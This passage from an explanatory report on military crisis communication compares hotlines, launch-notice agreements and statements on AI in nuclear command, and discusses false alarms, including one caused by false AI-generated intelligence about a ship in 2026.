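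| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | The same | Notice of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects on missile warning systems | No, only sensor warnings |
| Missile launch notices, 1988 | The same | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | No |
| Defense telephone link, 2008 | United States and China | Calls between defense officials | Yes, if both sides answer |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States and more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | Testing, training and oversight, including for systems that combine intelligence | Yes, but it is not binding |
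| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, only the launch decision |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | UN General Assembly | International discussion of all military uses of AI | In principle, but it creates no binding duties |
| UN resolution on AI and nuclear command, 2025 | UN General Assembly | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Only if the report enters those systems |

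The statement by Biden and Xi is useful because it rules out, at least politically, letting a machine order a nuclear strike. But it would not prevent a president from launching missiles after reading a false AI-assisted report, because a human would still have made the decision. The 2025 UN resolution covers somewhat more because it addresses nuclear command systems, which usually include early warning. As a General Assembly resolution, however, it does not bind governments, and several nuclear-armed states, including the United States, voted against it.

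Governments can ask any question over a hotline, so it is the most flexible of these measures. In the Port Sorrel example, the base commander's government could have explained that its ships left harbor as a precaution and would return in the morning. The rival might then have left its missile launchers in their barracks. But the rival could also suspect a trick. A government may also not want to ask about a threat, because the question could reveal how it learned of the threat or, in the case of a suspicious cargo, warn a real smuggler.

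Direct lines of communication can also stop a false alarm, but only if both sides use them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In March 2022 India did not warn Pakistan while its stray missile was in the air, although the two armies have a hotline. Their agreement to announce missile tests in advance covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles like this one.

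In October 2020, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley later said that intelligence had suggested China feared an attack. Trump and his senior officials insisted that nobody had told them about such intelligence and doubted that it existed, according to The Washington Times (2021). If Milley was right, his call may have calmed a false alarm in Beijing. Even if the officials were right and the false alarm was in Washington, the call took little effort and was mostly harmless.

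After the ship story appeared, Chinese analysts called for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed ahead of verification. China has an interest in making the American military look careless, but an agreement to ask before boarding each other's merchant ships could help both countries.

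Such an agreement would need a way to verify the answer. In 1993 China denied the accusation about the Yinhe, and the United States did not believe the denial until after the inspection. A call about the 2026 ship would probably have brought a similar denial, true but hard to distinguish from a lie. The call could still have led the two governments to agree on a port where both could inspect the cargo.
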